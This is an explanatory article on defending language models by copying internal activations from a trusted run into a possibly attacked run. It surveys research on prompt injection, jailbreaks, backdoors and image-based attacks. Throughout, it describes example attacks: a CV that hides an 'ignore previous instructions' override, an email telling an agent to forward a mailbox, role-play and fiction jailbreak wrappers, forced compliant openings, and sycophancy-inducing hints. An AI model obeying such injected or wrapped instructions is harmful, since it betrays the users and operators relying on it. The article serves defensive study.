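# Transplanting internal states from trusted inputs to defend a language model against untrusted ones

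## What does it mean to transplant a model's internal state?

Transplanting internal states is a way to defend a language model against hostile input. The defender runs the model once on an input they have verified (the trusted run) and once on an input that may contain an attack (the suspect run). In each run, the model computes many intermediate values before it produces an answer. The defender copies some of these values from the trusted run into the suspect run, or moves the suspect values partway towards the trusted ones, and the model then continues its computation. If the attack works by changing those values, reversing the change should stop it.

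The practice has no settled name. Some researchers call it patching and others call it re-anchoring, while a few use "activation patching" for a different intervention. Much of the evidence comes from laboratory interventions on small open models, which is weaker than evidence from defenses that somebody has tried to break.

### How text becomes activations

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, then passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, called attention and the MLP (a small feed-forward network), and both add their output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the work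 of layer l on one token as a sum:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here a is what attention adds and m is what the MLP adds. The vector h for one token at one layer is an activation. The token's vector, as it is updated from layer to layer, is called its residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and at any depth it is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. It may hold hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

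The MLP in a layer acts on each token separately, while attention mixes information across tokens (Patel, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026, *TokenGate*). This difference matters a great deal for security. For each token, attention computes three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and sums the values in proportion to those weights. If nine tenths of the weight falls on one hostile sentence, nine tenths of the mixture comes from that sentence's values. Information flows only forward, because a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

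Generation has two phases. In prompt processing, which many papers call "prefill", the model runs the whole input through all its layers and stores the keys and values it computes in the KV cache. In decoding, the model produces one token at a time, comparing each new token's query with the cached keys. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) describes keys and values as linear projections of the activations, meaning that the model multiplies each activation by fixed matrices to get them. So if someone changes an activation during prompt processing, the keys and values derived from it also change, and they stay changed for the rest of the answer.

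Suppose a web page in the prompt contains a hostile sentence. When the model writes the tenth word of its answer, the sentence can affect that word only through its keys and values at each layer, and through whatever attention has already carried from it into the vectors of later tokens, including the answer's earlier words. Researchers can test this by blocking the route. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied attacks that append an optimised string to a harmful request. They found that these attacks consistently fail when they blocked attention from that string to the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt.

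### Three threats and what the defender can trust

A transplant needs something trustworthy to copy from, and what the defender can trust depends on the attack.

In prompt injection, the defender trusts the user's instruction and the model, but not the data that the instruction is about. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Nothing in the model marks the recruiter's sentence as an instruction and the CV as data, because both arrive as tokens in one sequence. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many vulnerabilities of language-model applications to this mixing of instructions and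 data. It calls attacks like the one in the CV indirect prompt injection, because the attacker controls a resource that the model will read and never talks to the model directly.

NIST's glossary defines a jailbreak as a prompting attack in which the system's primary user tries to get around restrictions on its output, such as refusals. The defender can still trust the model, at least to refuse the same request when asked plainly. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the clean prompt, which is the bare request, from the wrapped prompt, which surrounds the same request with attack text or a misleading cue. For example, a model may refuse a direct request for help building a bomb but comply when the user asks for realistic fiction about building one.

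In the worst case, the attacker has planted a backdoor by interfering with training, so the model behaves as the attacker chose whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. *Patcher* (2026) distinguishes standard backdoors, which force one fixed response, from jailbreak backdoors, which turn off the model's refusals so that it follows any harmful request that comes with the trigger. The defender can't trust the input containing the trigger or the weights (the learned numbers that define the model). Even a reference run on harmless text uses weights that the attacker helped to shape.

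These categories partly overlap. For example, an attacker can inject a jailbreak through a web page. But a defender still has to decide who is trustworthy before picking a reference.

### The operation and its settings

Write h for an activation in the suspect run and h_ref for the matching activation in the trusted run. The transplant puts a new vector h' in the place of h:

h' = h + λ(h_ref − h)

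The number λ sets how far the activations h move toward the trusted activations h_ref. Suppose each has only two numbers, with h = (4, 1) and h_ref = (2, 5). The difference h_ref − h is (−2, 4), and we add λ times this difference to h. At λ = 0, the result is (4, 1), so h is unchanged. At λ = 0.5, it is (3, 3), halfway between the two runs. At λ = 1, it is (2, 5), a copy of the trusted state. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the same arithmetic applies to each.

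The formula does not specify which activations to treat. If the defender repairs a token at only one layer, later layers compute from the repaired vector, but their attention can bring the attack back in from tokens the defender left alone. Irpan and colleagues argue that patching more layers should therefore work better, because it leaves fewer paths by which the wrapper can affect the outcome. In their test of this idea, they overwrote the activations at all layers and all prompt positions, and left the response tokens untouched.

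Token positions raise an awkward practical problem, because two prompts rarely have the same length and "matching" then needs a rule. Irpan and colleagues padded their prompts on the left, so that the ends lined up. Another option is to intervene while the model writes its answer. Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, studied wrappers that make a model give wrong answers to maths problems, and replaced the activation at one layer for the first K generated tokens:

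h'(t) = h_ref(t) if t ≤ K, and h(t) otherwise

With K = 1 this changes a single vector, after which the run continues on its own.

The strength λ can also vary between inputs. *NeuroArmor* (2026) describes a defense that builds a small set of safe variants of each incoming prompt and compares the prompt's activation with theirs. If the activation deviates from theirs, the defense steers the model towards either a refusal or a helpful answer. Otherwise it doesn't intervene, which means λ is zero.

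Then there is the choice between the whole vector and a part of it. Elhage and colleagues point out that layers can store different information in different subspaces of the residual stream, and that a single attention head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions. If an attack disturbs just a few directions, copying the whole vector also throws away legitimate information about the suspect prompt. The defender can restrict the change with a projection P, a matrix that keeps some directions and sets the rest to zero:

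h' = h + λP(h_ref − h)

If P keeps only the second number in the example above, then λ = 1 gives (4, 5), with the first number unchanged from the suspect run. In a real model, the relevant directions seldom correspond to single numbers in the list, so someone has to find them first.

It helps to see what happens at the extreme. Suppose the defender copies the whole vector at every prompt position and every layer, including the token vectors at the bottom. Then nothing of the suspect prompt is left in the cache, and the model simply answers the trusted prompt. That is perfectly safe and rather pointless, since the defender could have used the trusted run's answer to begin with. A transplant earns its cost only if it keeps something from the suspect input that the defender wants, such as the candidate's actual work history in the CV case. It also presupposes a reference, which is often hard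 to come by, since no attacker supplies the clean version of a prompt. (A defender without one can add the same fixed direction to every input. That is a steering vector, a close relative of the transplant.)

A transplant requires access to the model's internals, because someone has to pause the computation between two layers, write in new numbers and let it resume. NIST distinguishes developers who release a model's weights from those who host the model and offer access through an API, a service that takes in a prompt and returns the output. Anyone with the hardware can perform a transplant on a model whose weights have been released, but only the provider can do so on a hosted model. A company that builds its recruiting tool on someone else's hosted model therefore cannot add this defense itself.

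### From locating a computation to defending one

The operation predates its use as a defense. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, adapted it from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates a cause's direct effect from its indirect effect through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug may affect a disease directly but also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. Vig and colleagues treated components inside a language model, such as single neurons, as the intermediate variable, which is the aspirin in this example.

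They studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model in their example gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. To measure how much of this increase runs through one particular neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man". This is a transplant of one number at λ = 1. They found that relatively few components accounted for much of the effect.

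Meng and colleagues used the same idea to find where a model recalls facts. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle", and saved all the activations. They ran it again with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model get the answer wrong. Then they repeated the noisy run and restored one activation to its saved value. Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. That is a large effect for changing one vector among hundreds, and may be why people later thought of repairing attacked runs this way.

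By 2023, when Zhang and Nanda published *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, the three runs had become a standard tool under names including activation patching, causal tracing and interchange intervention. Their example pairs "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in". If copying one component's activation from the first run into the second makes the model output "Paris", that component probably matters for the answer. They found that the results depend on how the second prompt is made. When they repeated the factual-recall experiment, corrupting the subject with random noise produced a peak two to five times as high as swapping in a different subject did. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces. A defender runs a similar risk when the trusted and suspect prompts match badly, because the mixed state may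 be one that neither prompt would produce alone.

These researchers wanted to locate a computation. They wrote both prompts themselves, knew the right answer, and learned most when a very small patch was enough. A defender, by contrast, has a prompt from a stranger, does not know which part of it is hostile, and cares little which neuron was responsible as long as the output is acceptable. Researchers still use patching for the older purpose. Tai calls it the standard probe for finding where a hijacked answer can be undone, and describes his own procedure as a diagnostic, not an adaptive defense.

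### Scoring a defense

Using patches for defense rather than localization calls for different measurements. Localization studies usually record how much a patch changes the probability of a known answer. Defenses must be judged by what the model does after the patch, usually by the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. For prompt injection, success can be trivial to check. In one common benchmark, the injected text tells the model to print the word "Hacked". Some papers report the share of attacks that fail instead. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) calls this the "defense win rate", so a rate of 95% means that 5% of attacks succeeded. Jailbreaks are harder to score because a person or a classifier must decide whether an answer really helps with the harmful request.

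A model that refuses everything has a jailbreak success rate of zero, so that rate means little without a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) scores the two separately. (The paper is among those that use "activation patching" loosely; the four methods it evaluates are steering methods.) For each request that had broken a given model, the researchers generated 19 harmful variants, which the repaired model should refuse, and 10 harmless neighbours, which it should answer. Five of the neighbours copy the structure of the original request, and five reuse its alarming words in an innocent context. The repaired models could score nearly the same as before on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while refusing many of the harmless neighbours, so a test of general ability can't replace testing on requests that resemble the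 attack.

For prompt injection, the corresponding question is whether the model still does the user's task, so the paper on activation consistency training also measures accuracy on tasks without injections. A transplant can interfere with the task because it copies whatever the trusted run contains. If the model was about to refuse in that run, the transplant may copy the refusal too.

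## Where does the trusted run come from, and why not just use its answer?

Researchers who write both the trusted and the attacked prompt can simply run the trusted one, but a deployed system receives only the attacked prompt. The defender therefore has to construct a trusted reference while the user waits. How well that works depends mostly on whether anything separates the attacker's text from the rest of the input.

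### Removing the retrieved data

Prompt injection is the easiest case. Here the model usually works as an agent, calling tools such as an email client or a web browser, and the hostile text arrives in a tool's output. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) points out that the software running the model already tracks where each tool result begins and ends. So the defender can always run the model on the user's instruction with the tool output deleted, without first finding the injection.

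A fuller reference keeps a cleaned copy of the tool output. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a firewall that uses a language model to compare the tool output with the user's task and remove any instructions to the agent that are unrelated to it. *AgentSentry* (2026) replays an agent's step under up to four conditions, with the user's request either intact or masked and the tool output either original or cleaned. The replays have no side effects, such as sending an email. AgentSentry compares the resulting actions and doesn't use activations, but a transplant could copy activations from a run like the replay with cleaned output.

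The quality of a cleaned reference depends on the cleaner, which is itself a language model reading hostile text. *CausalArmor* (2026) also warns that cleaning the tool output is often not enough, because the reasoning an agent writes between tool calls may already repeat the malicious instruction. A trusted run that kept this reasoning could still include the attack. *CausalArmor* therefore masks the earlier reasoning too and makes the agent plan again from the user's request and the cleaned data.

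### Removing the wrapper from a jailbreak

In a jailbreak, the attacker writes the whole user message, so it can't be split into trusted and untrusted parts. Irpan and colleagues had clean prompts to copy from because they had added the jailbreak wrappers themselves. They call it impractical to remove the wrappers from arbitrary harmful prompts, and they used their patching test to simulate a perfectly trained model rather than to propose a run-time defense.

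A short script could remove some wrappers. One example tells the model to play a boastful Quora user who would never begin an answer with "I can't", then puts a request about making an illegal drug between two rows of equals signs, so the script would only need to extract the text between them. Other examples are harder to separate because they hide harmful requests in long lists of harmless ones. A request for realistic fiction about building a bomb has no wrapper to remove, because the fiction and the request are the same sentence.

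The idea is also somewhat circular, because the defender's software must identify the real request in a message before it can unwrap it. Software that could do this reliably for unfamiliar attacks would already have found the harmful request, so the system could just refuse. If the software is unreliable, the trusted run may answer the wrong question. For example, when an honest novelist asks for a story, the software may strip the story away and leave a request the novelist never made.

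### Rewriting an image as text

Vision-language models take images along with text, so an attacker can move the harmful part of a request into the picture. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "How to make a bomb?" becomes "How to make this product?" next to a picture of a bomb. Models often fail to recognise this version as unsafe even when they recognise the danger in the written one.

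The natural reference is a run on the same request with the image put into words. Zou and colleagues' defense, ShiftDC, has the model describe the image, then runs the model on the question with this caption in place of the image. A defender can do this for any input, but it takes two extra passes through the model.

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, object that an accurate text-only counterpart is hard to derive. Captioning takes time and loses information, including the subtle changes to an image that some jailbreaks rely on. Losing those changes matters if the defender wants to identify the attack, but it may be harmless in a transplant, where the reference should lack them anyway. A caption that omits a bomb shown in the image is a more serious failure, because the text-only prompt then looks harmless too and its run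 contains no refusal to copy. The model also writes the caption from the attacker's image, so nobody has verified this reference in the way "trusted" suggests.

Jiang and colleagues therefore do without one and use the suspect run as its own baseline. They multiply each image token by a factor between 0 and 1, and search for the factors that move the final token's activation furthest towards the states typical of harmful requests. In a test on 100 jailbreak queries and 100 harmless ones, the activation moved much further for the jailbreak queries.

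### Dropping a forced opening

Some attacks leave the prompt alone and make the model's answer begin with compliant words such as "Sure, here is". The provider can see which words the caller put into the model's turn, so it can get an exact reference with almost no extra work by using the same prompt without those words.

This attack also shows that copying activations from a perfect reference can have no effect if the defender copies them at the wrong positions. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, notes that the activations over the prompt are bit-for-bit identical with and without the forced opening, because information only flows forward. Copying them changes nothing, however many prompt positions and layers the defender covers. The defender has to intervene on the answer, where the two runs contain different words, so Kwon used averages. Kwon took the mean activation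 over the early part of the answer in plain runs, subtracted the same mean for attacked runs, and added the difference to new attacked runs. Kwon estimated the difference on 260 prompts and tested it on 100 others.

### Averaging over verified inputs

An average is available for every threat above, because the defender computes it in advance. (A defender who suspects the model's weights needs a different kind of reference, which a later section takes up.) Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, use one to avoid needing a donor run, which is their term for the run that supplies the copied state. They compare runs in which an injection succeeded with runs in which the model resisted it, and take the direction d, of length 1, that separates the two averages. Then they edit a suspect activation h as follows:

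h' = h − λ · max(0, h·d − μ) · d

The product h·d measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and μ is the average of that measurement over benign prompts. If μ is 2, an activation that measures 5 has an excess of 3. Setting λ = 1 brings it back to 2, and a larger λ pushes it below the benign average. The edit leaves an activation that measures 1 unchanged because it is already below μ.

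Here the trusted inputs contribute one number for each direction, and nothing about the particular email or web page that the model is reading.

### The coverage dilemma

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an email. The email says the budget meeting has moved to Thursday at three, then tells the agent to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger.

If the reference is the run without the email, copying every activation at every prompt position removes the injection, but it also removes the mention of Thursday, and the model will probably reply that there is no email to summarise. The defender could instead copy fewer activations. Copying those of the user's instruction does nothing, because the instruction comes before the email and its activations are the same in both runs. Copying only at the last token of the prompt may correct the first word of the answer, but every later word can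 still draw on the cached keys and values of the hostile sentence. Copying only at the positions of the hostile sentence requires knowing where it is, and a defender who knows that can delete the sentence instead.

A trusted run on a cleaned email does include the meeting, so copying everything from it produces a good summary. But the trusted run can produce the same summary by itself, which makes the transplant unnecessary. The firewall works this way, giving the agent only the cleaned text.

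The transplant is redundant if the trusted run already contains what the user needs. Otherwise, copying all of its internal states loses that information, and copying only some of them leaves a path for the attack.

Both halves of the dilemma occur in practice. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), an interpretability study without an attacker, patches the residual stream only at the last token before the model's choice, on the grounds that patching all positions is uninformative. Yu and colleagues measured the effect of too little coverage by applying a donor-free edit to 96 runs of Qwen-2.5-7B on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as paying bills while some tool outputs contain injections. When they edited a single token at layer 24, 54% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 32% when they edited the whole tool output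 at the same layer. The single-token edit failed mostly in runs that had already taken three or more steps.

The dilemma matters less for jailbreaks, because a defender who somehow has the clean request rarely needs anything else. The system can run that request and return the result, whether it is a refusal or an answer. Similarly, a provider can discard a forced opening and let the model start its answer freely, unless callers have good reasons to force one, such as making the output begin in a certain data format.

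### Ways out of the dilemma

The dilemma assumes that the attack and the useful content can't be separated within a position. If they occupy different parts of the activation, a defender can intervene at every untrusted position and replace only the part that the attack disturbs. Whether they do seems to vary between attacks.

ShiftDC is the clearest case for separation. Zou and colleagues first compute a safety direction s, the difference between average activations on safe and unsafe text requests. For each new input, they take the activation x_image from the run with the image and x_text from the run with the caption, and remove only the part of their difference that lies along s:

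x' = x_image − P(x_image − x_text)

P is the projection onto s, and this is the projected transplant with λ = 1. The captioned run sets the component along s, which represents how dangerous the request looks, and the image run supplies everything else. Zou and colleagues also found that pairing a harmful request with a blank image moves the activations towards the safe side. A blank image has almost no content, so at least some of this shift is separable from what a picture shows.

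Their results also show why one shouldn't simply use the trusted run's answer. Captions drop colour, texture and the arrangement of objects, so they can be too poor to answer from, but they are evidently still good enough to correct one direction in the model's internal state. On MM-Vet, which poses open-ended questions about images, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 30.5 without any defense, 30.4 with ShiftDC and 25.4 with ECSO, an earlier defense that converts images into text. For Qwen-VL-7B the corresponding scores were 40.9, 39.7 and 30.3.

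To handle injected text, Yu and colleagues looked for a direction that separates instructions from data. They kept the command fixed and varied its role, as in "Execute this request: Calculate 24 plus 76" and "Summarize this note: Calculate 24 plus 76". The average difference between the two roles gives the direction, and a transplant can then swap only the coordinate along it. They stress that swapping the full state carries over every difference between the two runs. In a test without any attack, swapping this one coordinate at later layers changed the model's choice of tool in most cases. With the email, the model would ideally still be able to read the hostile sentence but would treat it as data, so it could even warn the user in its summary that the email contains a request for the mailbox.

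Averaging over many runs avoids the problem in a similar way. Russinovich fits a direction from pairs of episodes that differ in whether the model followed an embedded instruction, then subtracts it from the vector at every token of every tool result. This covers every position the attacker can write to, so nobody has to locate the injection. The rest of each vector, including whatever represents Thursday, changes little. But the edit no longer depends on any particular trusted run, so it has the strengths and weaknesses of any other steering vector.

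The separation can fail, though, for example when the user did ask the agent to make a payment and the injected text changes only the account number. Russinovich calls this parameter manipulation, because the agent makes a legitimate call with an argument that the attacker chose. CounterSteer resisted these attacks only partly. Russinovich could read the decision to use the attacker's value from the activations when the model wrote out the argument, but not at the earlier points examined. If that is right, there may be nothing distinctive to replace at the email's tokens, because the malicious account number appears where an honest one would.

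Using the trusted run only during training also avoids the dilemma. A developer who writes the wrapper already has the clean prompt, and can train the model to reach similar states with and without the wrapper. The trained model then needs no second run. Irpan and colleagues took this approach. The difficulty is then in choosing the training pairs, because people still have to supply the clean prompts and the ways of wrapping them.

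### Lining up the tokens

A defender who has a suitable reference must still match tokens between two prompts of different lengths. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes this as a general problem for methods that work position by position. Researchers have often avoided it by generating all their prompts from one template, or by hand-picking a few tokens that play the same role in each prompt.

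Left-padding works well when the attacker's text comes first. Suppose the clean prompt has 20 tokens and the attacker puts a 10-token wrapper in front of it. If the defender adds ten blank tokens to the front of the clean version, the padding lines up with the wrapper, and the prompt's 20 tokens line up with the same 20 tokens in the wrapped version. This suits an example in Irpan and colleagues' paper, where a sentence claiming that a maths expert usually answers (B) precedes the question.

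If the wrapper comes at the end instead, the same rule puts every token of the request ten places away from its counterpart, and the last ten tokens of the request line up with the attacker's text. A transplant would write one word's state into another word's position, so later tokens would attend to keys and values that belong to the wrong words. Many jailbreaks add text on both sides of the request, as the Quora example does with its closing reminder to stay in character.

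A more cautious rule is to use only the matching suffix, the longest stretch of identical tokens at the end of both prompts. Irpan and colleagues adopted this rule for training after finding that consistency at all token positions led to "divergent behavior". The suffix always contains at least one token, because every prompt closes with the same end marker. But if the attacker adds text at the end of the message, the suffix shrinks to little more than that marker. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their method less effective against such jailbreaks, although it still reduced them. This is another form of the coverage dilemma, because the positions that are safe to align may be too few to keep the attack out.

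Other researchers stretch one prompt to fit the other. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* uses section headings that both prompts share as anchors, and maps the positions between them in proportion. If a section runs from token a to token b in one prompt and from a' to b' in the other, position p goes to

p' = a' + (p − a)(b' − a')/(b − a)

If a section covers tokens 10 to 20 in one prompt and 12 to 32 in the other, the midpoint, token 15, maps to token 22. This works when both prompts follow the same form, but an attacker has no reason to keep to that form. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) covers jailbreaks of any format and length. Its method matches the formatting tokens after the user's message one to one, since they are the same for every prompt. For the message itself, it repeats or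 drops activations of the original request until the lengths agree. Stretching a ten-word request to fit a hundred-word story would repeat each activation about ten times and pair it with words that may be unrelated to it. That may be acceptable for explaining why a jailbreak succeeded, but it is a crude way to build a state from which a model should write a sensible answer.

Researchers who require exact alignment discard inputs that don't line up, which a defender can't do. *What's in a Name?* (2026) studies how models react to made-up drug names, and keeps only sets of prompts in which the names all have the same number of tokens and so do the full prompts. This requirement, together with one that the effect be measurable, left 168 sets. Yu and colleagues likewise used 100 length-matched pairs for their tool-choice tests.

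### How close a clean twin can come

Agents complicate this further, because the attacked and clean runs can take different actions and end up with different histories. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, checked how much this matters. They needed clean twins to train and test injection detectors. A clean twin is the same moment, just before the agent acts, in a run of the same task without the injection.

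The clean and attacked runs both came from AgentDojo. Kale and Vishwanath tested four open models on a quarter of its combinations of user task and attacker task. They repeated each clean run's tool calls with the injection added to the data, then compared the resulting prompt with the one the attacked agent had actually received. The two matched token for token in 85–89% of pairs, so in those pairs the clean prompt differed from the attacked one only in the injected text. Most pairs matched because the injection usually arrives before the two runs diverge. In the remaining pairs the runs had already diverged, which can happen without an attack because the models chose their words with some randomness.

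These are good conditions for a transplant. Every token before the injection has the same activation in both runs. The tokens after it are the same words, shifted by the difference in length, so aligning the runs from the end matches them up. This match lasts only until the agent acts on the injection. After that, later tool calls and results can differ too, and the twin becomes a worse reference with each step.

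The figure also depends on AgentDojo's design, which marks the slots where injections go and supplies the harmless text that belongs there. In one of Kale and Vishwanath's examples, a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The clean file lists a car rental for 98.70. In the attacked file, the car rental is replaced by instructions, signed with the user's name, to send a payment to the attacker's account. A defender who receives only the attacked file can delete those instructions but can't recover the car rental, and so couldn't build the clean twin to use as a reference.

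## Does copying trusted states into a suspect run stop the attack?

Google DeepMind ran the most direct test of what a transplant can do when the defender has a usable reference, but the test used a misleading hint instead of an attack. Most of the other run-time evidence comes from models that take images, where a written description can stand in for the untrusted input.

### The procedure in order

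A transplant at run time has five steps:

1. Run the model on the trusted prompt and save the activations after each layer that the defender wants to treat.
2. Decide which token of the trusted prompt corresponds to which token of the suspect prompt.
3. Start the suspect run. After each treated layer, overwrite the activations with the saved ones, or shift them part of the way, before the next layer reads them.
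4. Stop at a chosen token, usually the last one of the prompt.
5. Let the model write its answer without further interference.

The fourth step is needed because the answer's words have no fixed counterpart in the trusted run. Once the two answers differ by a word, it is no longer clear which activations match. But stopping there also leaves the answer exposed to any influence the attacker still has through the cache.

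### A misleading hint in an exam question

Irpan and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2 2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and added a suggestion that a wrong answer was right. Models often go along with such suggestions, a failing called sycophancy. The trusted run used the same question without the suggestion.

Without patching, the model avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time. Patching layer 20 alone raised this to 65%, and patching all layers raised it to 86%. Irpan and colleagues attribute the remaining 14% to the model either getting the fact wrong or attending to the suggestion while writing its answer, after the patching had stopped.

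A rough calculation suggests that the first cause could account for nearly all of it. The versions of Gemma 2 2B that they later trained score about 59% on ordinary MMLU questions. If the untrained model is similar, it gets about 41% wrong without a hint. Each question has three wrong options, so if the hint names one of them at random, the model would pick that option about 14% of the time even if the hint had no influence. By this estimate, the full transplant removed nearly all of the hint's effect, and layer 20 alone removed a bit less than half.

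How impressive the 86% is depends on which tokens they patched, and their descriptions conflict. The paper's method section says that they overwrote every prompt position, but one of its figure captions says that they changed only the tokens that end both prompts. Irpan, Turner and colleagues also give the second description in their Alignment Forum post. If they overwrote everything, the patched run was close to a rerun of the clean prompt, and the 86% mostly confirms that the model isn't sycophantic without a hint. If they patched only the shared ending, the transplant worked even though the hint stayed in the cache and the model could still attend to it while answering.

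The layer-20 result fits the second description better. If every position were overwritten at layer 20, no information from the hint would reach the later layers, so the first word of the answer should match the clean run. The 21-point gap between overwriting one layer and overwriting all layers would then have to come from later words of the answer or from a side effect of the padding. If the hint's own tokens kept their activations, the layers after 20 could still attend to them, which would easily explain the gap.

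This experiment tests a misleading cue, not a jailbreak. It involved no harmful request or refusal, and nobody was trying to get past the patch. Irpan and colleagues report no run-time patching of jailbreak prompts; for those they went straight to training. They also don't report how often the patched model chose the right answer, rather than just avoiding one particular wrong answer. And they didn't compare the patch with an equally large but meaningless change. Kwon's transfer of refusal states and Tai's patches for hijacked arithmetic, discussed in the next section, provide more evidence on that.

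### Why an image can hide a harmful request

With vision-language models, the defender can approximate a trusted run by replacing the image with a caption. To see how images affect the model's internal state, Zou and colleagues first trained a simple classifier to tell safe requests from unsafe ones using only the activation of the prompt's last token. On text requests, it was right about 90% of the time in the middle layers. A classifier trained the same way on requests with images was right only about 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. When they applied the text classifier to the image requests, it labelled about 70% of the unsafe ones as safe.

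The image moves the activation partly in a direction that makes the request look safer. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, measures how closely the movement lines up with the safety direction. It was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. This is a correlation between groups sorted by outcome, but it suggests what to correct.

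### Deriving the correction

The previous section gave ShiftDC's formula. It follows in three steps. First, subtract the activation of the captioned run from that of the image run, which gives the total shift m:

m = x_image − x_text

Next, find how much of m lies along the safety direction s, which points from unsafe requests to safe ones:

P(m) = (m·s / |s|²) s

Finally, start from the captioned run and add back only the rest of the shift:

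x' = x_text + (m − P(m)) = x_image − P(m)

If x_text = (1, 2), x_image = (8, 3) and s = (3, 4), the shift m is (7, 1). Its dot product with s is 25, which happens to equal |s|², so P(m) is (3, 4) and the corrected activation x' is (5, −1). The activation's dot product with s is 11 in the captioned run and 36 in the image run, so the image made the request look much safer. The correction brings it back to 11. The remaining shift, (4, −3), is at right angles to s and holds whatever else the image contributed.

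These are activations of the last prompt token, so the image's tokens keep the keys and values that the attacker gave them. The reasoning in the previous section implies that changing so few activations should not be enough. It may be enough here because the goal is to make the model refuse, and the opening words of its answer largely determine whether it does. Irpan and colleagues cite a similar hypothesis that a jailbreak becomes much easier once the attacker has got past the first few steps of the answer.

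With this method, Zou and colleagues got their worst results when they corrected all 32 layers and their best when they started in the middle. They suspect that early layers don't yet represent safety as a clean direction, so there is little to project onto. A transplant that copies the whole vector, like the one on Gemma, doesn't depend on such a direction, so it doesn't have this problem.

### What ShiftDC achieves

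Zou and colleagues tested ShiftDC on two collections of attacks. MM-SafetyBench covers 13 scenarios, with the harmful part of each request in a generated picture, an image of the words, or both. Each FigStep attack contains an image of the opening of a harmful list, such as "Steps to", and a request for the model to fill in the list.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShiftDC lowered the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench's images of words from 69.3% to 39.7%, and on FigStep from 62.4% to 8.5%. The effect on MM-SafetyBench varied widely by scenario, with the rate falling from 70.3% to 6.4% for illegal activity but only from 100% to 98% for financial advice. In five of the scenarios, which cover politics and professional advice, the model complies with 82–97% of the requests when they come as plain text, so the trusted run contains little refusal to copy.

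The most informative comparison for transplants is with ECSO, which, as Zou and colleagues ran it, just answers from the caption. This amounts to using the trusted run's answer. ECSO reached 43.0% on the drawn words and 9.7% on FigStep, only slightly worse than ShiftDC. The transplant therefore adds little safety over the trusted run, and the case for it depends on its better answers to ordinary questions about images. ShiftDC did well on such questions in their tests. On MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about images, LLaVA's perception score was 1507.4 both with and without it.

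They also checked for false alarms by asking the models whether harmless requests were harmful, and the error rate rose by at most 1.6 points. But they tested only ordinary requests, not harmless ones that closely resemble attacks, where Canesse and colleagues found the damage from steering methods.

The attack figures also call for caution because Zou and colleagues count a response as safe if it contains any phrase from a list of refusal keywords, which includes "However", "In fact" and "important to note". A model could give full instructions, add "However, be careful", and still be counted as safe. Keyword scoring can also overstate an attack's success. Jiang and colleagues tested an undefended model on 977 harmful written requests, each paired with a harmless image. The attack success rate was 66.5% when scored by keywords, but 4.7% when GPT-4o judged whether the responses were actually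 harmful.

### A second laboratory's test

Jiang and colleagues tested ShiftDC alongside their own defense, Dynamic Token Reweighting, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last column is for AdaShield, a written instruction to check the image for harmful content.

| Image in the attack | No defense | ShiftDC | Token reweighting | Written instruction |
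|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated picture (MM-SafetyBench) | 71.3% | 10.9% | 6.4% | 9.1% |
| Drawn words (MM-SafetyBench) | 75.5% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Generated picture (HADES) | 41.7% | 18.1% | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| Picture with optimised noise (HADES) | 75.3% | 61.3% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
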